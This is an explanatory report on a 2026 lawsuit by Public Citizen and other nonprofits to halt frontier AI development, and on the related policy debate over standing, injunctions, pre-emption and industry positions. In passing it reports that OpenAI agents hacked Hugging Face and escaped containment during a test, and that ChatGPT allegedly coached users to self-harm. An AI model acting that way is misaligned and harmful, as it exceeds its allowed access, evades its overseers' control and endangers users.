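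In a press statement included in an email to supporters that Sommer reposted, Weissman accused executives of "unhinged risk-taking at the public's expense". He said the suit asks for a ruling that the companies' conduct is already illegal and an order to "freeze further AI development". He did not say when the freeze should end. Elsewhere in the email, he and Gilbert wrote that the companies must pause "the most dangerous AI systems until enforceable safety standards are in place."

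That version would end once lawmakers or regulators had set the standards, so it is closer to Public Citizen's usual demand that companies prove a product safe before selling it. It is also easier to defend because it leaves the long-term decision to elected officials.

### Can these plaintiffs sue?

The companies will probably argue first that the plaintiff lacks *standing*, meaning a real stake in the case. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show an injury and a loss of money or property caused by the practice in question, so worry about human extinction isn't enough.

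The four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with threats from the companies' models. The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time helping its members respond to an insurer's policy on out-of-network referrals. The court held that diverting resources in this way can give an organisation standing to sue if it was pursuing a genuine, existing mission, the practice threatened that mission, and the resources were spent independently of the lawsuit.

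Public Citizen can easily show that its mission predates the suit, because it has published on AI since 2023. Proving that it diverted resources may be harder. The group already campaigns against dangerous corporate conduct, so the companies can argue that its AI spending was ordinary business. A judge may also want evidence that the lost staff time belonged to the named plaintiff, the lobbying corporation Public Citizen, Inc., and not to the separate foundation that does the research. The plaintiffs would then have to connect the loss to each company, including the three missing from the complaint's opening list of incidents.

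An earlier suit with a similar aim, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), was dismissed by a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer, wanted OpenAI's products kept out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures. The judge found his predicted harms too speculative, pointing to the repeated use of "could" and "may" in his allegations. Hunt also hadn't shown that the harms would affect him differently from anyone else in the state. The judge added that stopping OpenAI would have helped little while its competitors carried on.

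The November suit avoids some of these problems. The plaintiffs describe events that have already happened, and they sued five developers at once. They also chose a state court, where the stricter federal test that Hunt failed doesn't apply. Hunt's defeat was only partial, since the judge let him amend most of his claims, including public nuisance.

### Would a judge order a freeze?

Lawyers were sceptical of this sort of case before Public Citizen filed. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* examined whether anyone can sue before disaster strikes, and its headline gave the lawyers' answer as "Not So Fast". Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks the injunction is much harder to justify. He objects that the plaintiffs assume people can't control a system they don't fully understand. Aircraft and medicines aren't completely predictable either, and governments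 allow them because people can test, monitor and limit the risks.

In the email that Sommer reposted, Platkin argues that a company acts in a "patently illegal" way if it develops and sells something it knows to be unsafe. That is too broad, because companies lawfully sell motorcycles and cigarettes. The plaintiffs need to show that these particular practices break existing law. That looks feasible for hacking, since breaking into someone else's computer is already illegal, although a judge would still have to decide when a developer is legally responsible for what its agent did. It looks much harder for developing superintelligence, because the companies can point to the Sanders-Casar bill and ask why Congress would need to ban something already unlawful. The plaintiffs' best reply is probably public nuisance, which can cover dangerous conduct that no statute specifically mentions.

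The order would also be hard to word. A judge would have to define "more capable," and a new model might be better than the last at programming but worse at biology. A change that made a model more reliable could count as a forbidden improvement even if it also made the model safer. The ban on AI-directed research has a similar problem, because someone would have to decide when an AI system stops assisting a researcher and starts directing the work. California judges can also refuse an injunction under this law if it would draw them into complex economic policy, and whether the United States should stop building better AI is a very large policy question for a trial judge. A narrower order, such as one requiring outside approval before a company gives agents internet access, would be easier to write and enforce.

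The pre-emption fight could also matter here. If Congress barred states from regulating model development, the companies might argue that the federal law prohibited a freeze under a California statute. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on the federal law's wording.

As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling, and no defendant had filed a response. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately reply to reporters, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

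State governments are seeking narrower court orders. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Their cases combine a present-day harm with a catastrophic risk, which Public Citizen and its allies did not do with chatbots. State attorneys general also don't usually have to prove that they lost money themselves.

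Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed it, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, Claims Journal reported. The motion may not have caused the pause, because the Hugging Face breach had already given OpenAI a reason to stop. But OpenAI will find it harder to tell a judge in San Francisco that pausing is impossible now that it has paused once by choice.

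## How does his position differ from those of AI safety groups, AI ethics researchers and industry?

Weissman thinks the most urgent need is binding law, liability and enforcement against AI companies, whether the harm is a deepfake scam or a bioweapon. This has let Public Citizen work with groups that have very different concerns. In June 2026 it joined more than 100 signatories of a letter to congressional leaders, which the advertising watchdog Check My Ads published as *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. The signatories included the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups known mainly for work on present-day harms, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which later joined Public Citizen's lawsuit. These groups all want rules for AI companies, but they disagree about why and about what they would concede to get them.

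### Harm already shown or catastrophe foreseen

The trade association NetChoice (2024) and seven allies urged Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, arguing that the harms it addressed were "entirely theoretical". They wrote that nobody had used an AI model to cause mass casualties, and that the state could punish people who misused AI without regulating how companies built it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), in a letter to Newsom, called the bill's requirements premature.

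None of the incidents in the November 2026 lawsuit came close to causing mass casualties, so NetChoice's factual point still holds. Its remedy, a law against misuse, looks weaker. No human was directing OpenAI's agents when they hacked Hugging Face, so there would have been no misuser to punish. Punishment afterwards is also a poor way to deal with an engineered pandemic.

AI safety groups would act earlier than Weissman. The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 pause letter. Its head, Anthony Aguirre, said in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024) that the veto left Californians exposed to cyberattacks, autonomous crimes and biological weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, welcomed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on federal testing. According to MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight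 Legislation*, the government would test for loss of control and for use as a weapon, and would use the results to advise Congress on further rules. Tests are a way to find out whether a danger is only theoretical before anyone gets hurt. But OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so the tests also need careful containment.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to *longtermism*, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. If expected harm is summed over everyone who might ever live, even a 1 per cent chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp reply that such probabilities are only the opinions of polled experts and, unlike the odds of a coin flip, can't be checked by repeated trials. They add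 that human rights don't fit into the sum at all. They also suggest that rights violations could lead to disaster by eroding democracy, since a weakened democracy can't coordinate against existential threats.

Their objection works well against arguments that count trillions of unborn people, but much less well against SB 53, which sets a far lower threshold for catastrophe. Legislators who distrust every estimate still have to decide whether to prepare for a catastrophe.

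Public Citizen mostly avoids this argument, because its principle of proof before sale doesn't require anyone else to estimate the probability of catastrophe first. This helps explain how Weissman could rank harms by certainty in 2023 and still support a lawsuit over catastrophic risk in 2026.

### Are the executives' warnings hype?

Some AI ethics researchers think companies talk about extinction to escape regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case for AlgorithmWatch in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, comparing the AI industry with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead draw attention to future dangers, which makes current harms look small and their companies look like the only ones that can control the technology.

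Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction warning and praising voluntary rules in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. US and Commission documents from 2016 and 2021 had not listed societal collapse among AI's risks.

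The timing fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it also fits a simpler one, that officials became more worried because the models had improved so much. He doubts that executives planned the strategy at a secret meeting. NetChoice's letter is also a problem for his theory, because the trade groups fought a bill on catastrophic risk with something close to the old tobacco argument. If talk of catastrophe protects companies from regulation, it's odd that their allies called the catastrophe theoretical. He could answer that executives get credit for candour while trade groups do the lobbying, but that isn't the strategy he describes.

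The executives don't agree with one another either. Swenson reported that some have backed slower development so that safety measures can catch up. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for this in September 2026, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips for training AI models, opposed it. Both men's companies have money at stake. Amodei's call would hurt Anthropic's business only if it led to an actual slowdown, and safety groups have not treated it as proof of good behaviour. On 18 November, Aguirre's institute publicised a condemnation of Anthropic by "leading figures" for what it called a reckless race to build AI that improves itself.

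Weissman's colleague J.B. Branch had by then found a way to use the companies' warnings without vouching for them. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. They said there was a "limited window" to prepare, and that hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure would otherwise be at risk. According to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, the companies wanted governments to pay for cyber defence and to give hospitals, utilities and local authorities access to defensive AI.

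Branch accused the companies of hypocrisy in Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, saying they had released dangerous systems and paid lobbyists to weaken or block safeguards, and were now asking the government for help. He argued that a threat serious enough for urgent government action was serious enough for "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability".

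The companies don't appear to have answered him directly. They could say that attackers will use models from all over the world, as the letter warned, so a hospital needs better defences whatever Congress does about American developers. That would be a fair argument for the spending, but not for exempting the companies from binding rules. Anthropic could add that it had supported regulation in California, which makes Branch's charge too sweeping. But his argument doesn't depend on whether the warning is true. ARI's Carson argued similarly about the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, saying that if Silicon Valley is right about what it is building, Congress needs to get serious about oversight.

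A conditional warning is not enough for the November lawsuit, so Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and their co-plaintiffs offer the executives' predictions as evidence that the danger is real. This gives weight to claims that critics like Kayser-Bril call a distraction. If a judge accepted the predictions, a court would be backing the companies' claims about how powerful their products will become.

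Weissman and Gilbert told supporters that the recorded incidents mattered "even leaving aside" such claims. They are partly right, because the hacking could support an order to contain AI agents better even if the executives had said nothing. But the hacking alone can't justify stopping all more capable models or banning superintelligence. To justify those measures, the plaintiffs need a forecast, and they take much of theirs from the executives.

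Still, the suit uses the companies' warnings against them. Müller and Spielkamp complain that companies can warn publicly about extinction without hurting their current business, but the freeze the plaintiffs seek would cost them a great deal. The plaintiffs also share AlgorithmWatch's objection to treating superintelligence as inevitable, since they are asking a judge to stop it.

### Do company promises count?

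Anthropic backed SB 53 in September 2025, before it became law, and called it a "trust but verify" approach. *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the company already published safety policies of the kind the bill required. Anthropic argued that making them mandatory for everyone would stop rivals from dropping their safeguards to get ahead. It preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. The position was self-interested, since the law would add little to what Anthropic was already spending, but the argument about rivals is a good one.

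Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step, but says it provides no systematic way to check that companies keep their commitments, so the state would have to rely on whistleblowers, journalists and its attorney general's suspicions. The law also sets no minimum standard. A company could publish a plan saying it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk, and could drop a promise by publishing a new version of the plan. SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on the market.

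Aguirre had made a related point about SB 1047, which he said only held the largest companies to safety testing they had already promised. He thought their lobbying against the bill showed that they wanted to be "accountable to no one". On this point, Public Citizen is close to ARI and Aguirre and far from companies that want credit for voluntary plans. But both safety groups were discussing catastrophic risk, while Public Citizen wants enforcement to cover chatbots and biased decisions as well, which would require different tests.

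The companies' own proposals differ a good deal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework spelled out pre-emption in far more detail than how to measure risk or who would assess it. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, so a faithful copy would come close to Public Citizen's standard, which requires proof before sale.

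Industry support also tends to weaken over outside checks. Under the draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, licensed outside organisations would check large developers twice a year. NetChoice broadly supported the draft. But its policy director, Patrick Hedger, objected to "aggressive" audits that he said could expose trade secrets, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

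### Federal rules in exchange for state powers

Safety groups liked much of the Obernolte-Trahan draft but opposed its pre-emption clause, which would have banned state laws about model development for three years. States could still have regulated how people used AI. Carson called the ban a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state law into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it pre-empts.

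Public Citizen was on the same side. It had joined ARI and other groups in gathering thousands of petitions from voters in Trahan's home state, according to MacKenzie in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, Branch mocked the idea that Congress would produce safeguards "eventually". In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), he said the bill was "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it.

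Public Citizen and the other signatories of a coalition letter argued that a ban on regulating AI development might also threaten laws on chatbots. Companies usually stop a model from doing something dangerous by training it not to, they argued, so almost any rule about an AI product's behaviour could count as a rule about development. Their example was AB 1064, a California bill to protect children from certain AI systems. The bill was about deployment, but critics said companies would have to change how they trained their models. The signatories feared that the mere threat of a lawsuit would deter a state attorney general with a small budget. The draft's exception for laws on use would give a state a good argument in court, but the state would first have to pay for the case.

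In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a narrower ban, which covers new state obligations for AI developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The revised bill won over several people in AI safety. In Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said it was meaningfully better than the draft. A sponsor's office picked these quotations, so they don't show how most safety groups felt. Even in this collection, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

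Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the ban would start at once, while the private auditors meant to oversee the companies would take years to set up. The ban was narrower than before, but it was now permanent rather than limited to three years. Developers would still decide for themselves whether to release a risky model, although the government could halt it.

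The Alliance for Secure AI was more pragmatic. Its senior policy manager urges legislators in *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026) not to let the dispute over pre-emption block a frontier bill. For a group concerned with catastrophic risk, strong federal rules on frontier models might be worth some loss of state power. Public Citizen has less reason to accept that trade because its main causes would gain nothing from it, though the narrower ban should ease its fear for state laws on chatbots. It is unclear whether Public Citizen changed its view after the revision.

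### A patchwork of laws, and China

Industry usually argues for pre-emption by saying that companies can't follow 50 sets of rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned of a "patchwork" in 2024, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) uses the same word to justify a national standard. Public Citizen and its co-signatories reply that states have passed few such laws and have deliberately made them similar. Knapp agrees, and thinks the laws in California, New York and Illinois are becoming a national standard without help from Congress.

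For frontier models, the reply is convincing so far. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours in urgent cases, and New York gives them 72 hours. A company can obey both by meeting whichever deadline is shorter. Election deepfake laws vary a lot between states, but they regulate political messages, which the FRONTIER Act isn't about. The companies would have a better case if they could name something one state requires of frontier developers and another forbids.

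The other argument is that regulation would let China win the race to build advanced AI. President Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves while promoting rapid development to stay ahead of China. According to Common Dreams, Branch answers that the industry spent years using China as a reason to keep the government out, then asked the government to help with a danger the industry had created.

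Public Citizen also points to public opinion in an April memo, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), which collects polls from many organisations. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In another poll that year, 57 per cent opposed using a defence bill to stop states regulating AI, and 19 per cent supported it. A 2024 poll found that three-quarters of voters in each party preferred a careful approach over racing to develop extremely powerful AI.

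Public Citizen's memo reflects its advocacy. It says voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but many of the polls found support for rules or a slower pace, which is a much milder view. In one of them, only 17 per cent thought expert-level AI should never be developed. Some of the polls came from groups campaigning for regulation, including the Future of Life Institute. The question about China described the careful option as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. Still, Gallup had no obvious stake in the answer, so the results make it hard for companies to claim that the public wants them left alone.

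But a poll can't show what Chinese developers would do while American ones paused. Public Citizen wants a San Francisco judge to order a freeze that would bind five American developers but not Chinese companies. A law requiring proof of safety before sale would partly address this problem, because Congress could also apply it to Chinese models sold in the United States.
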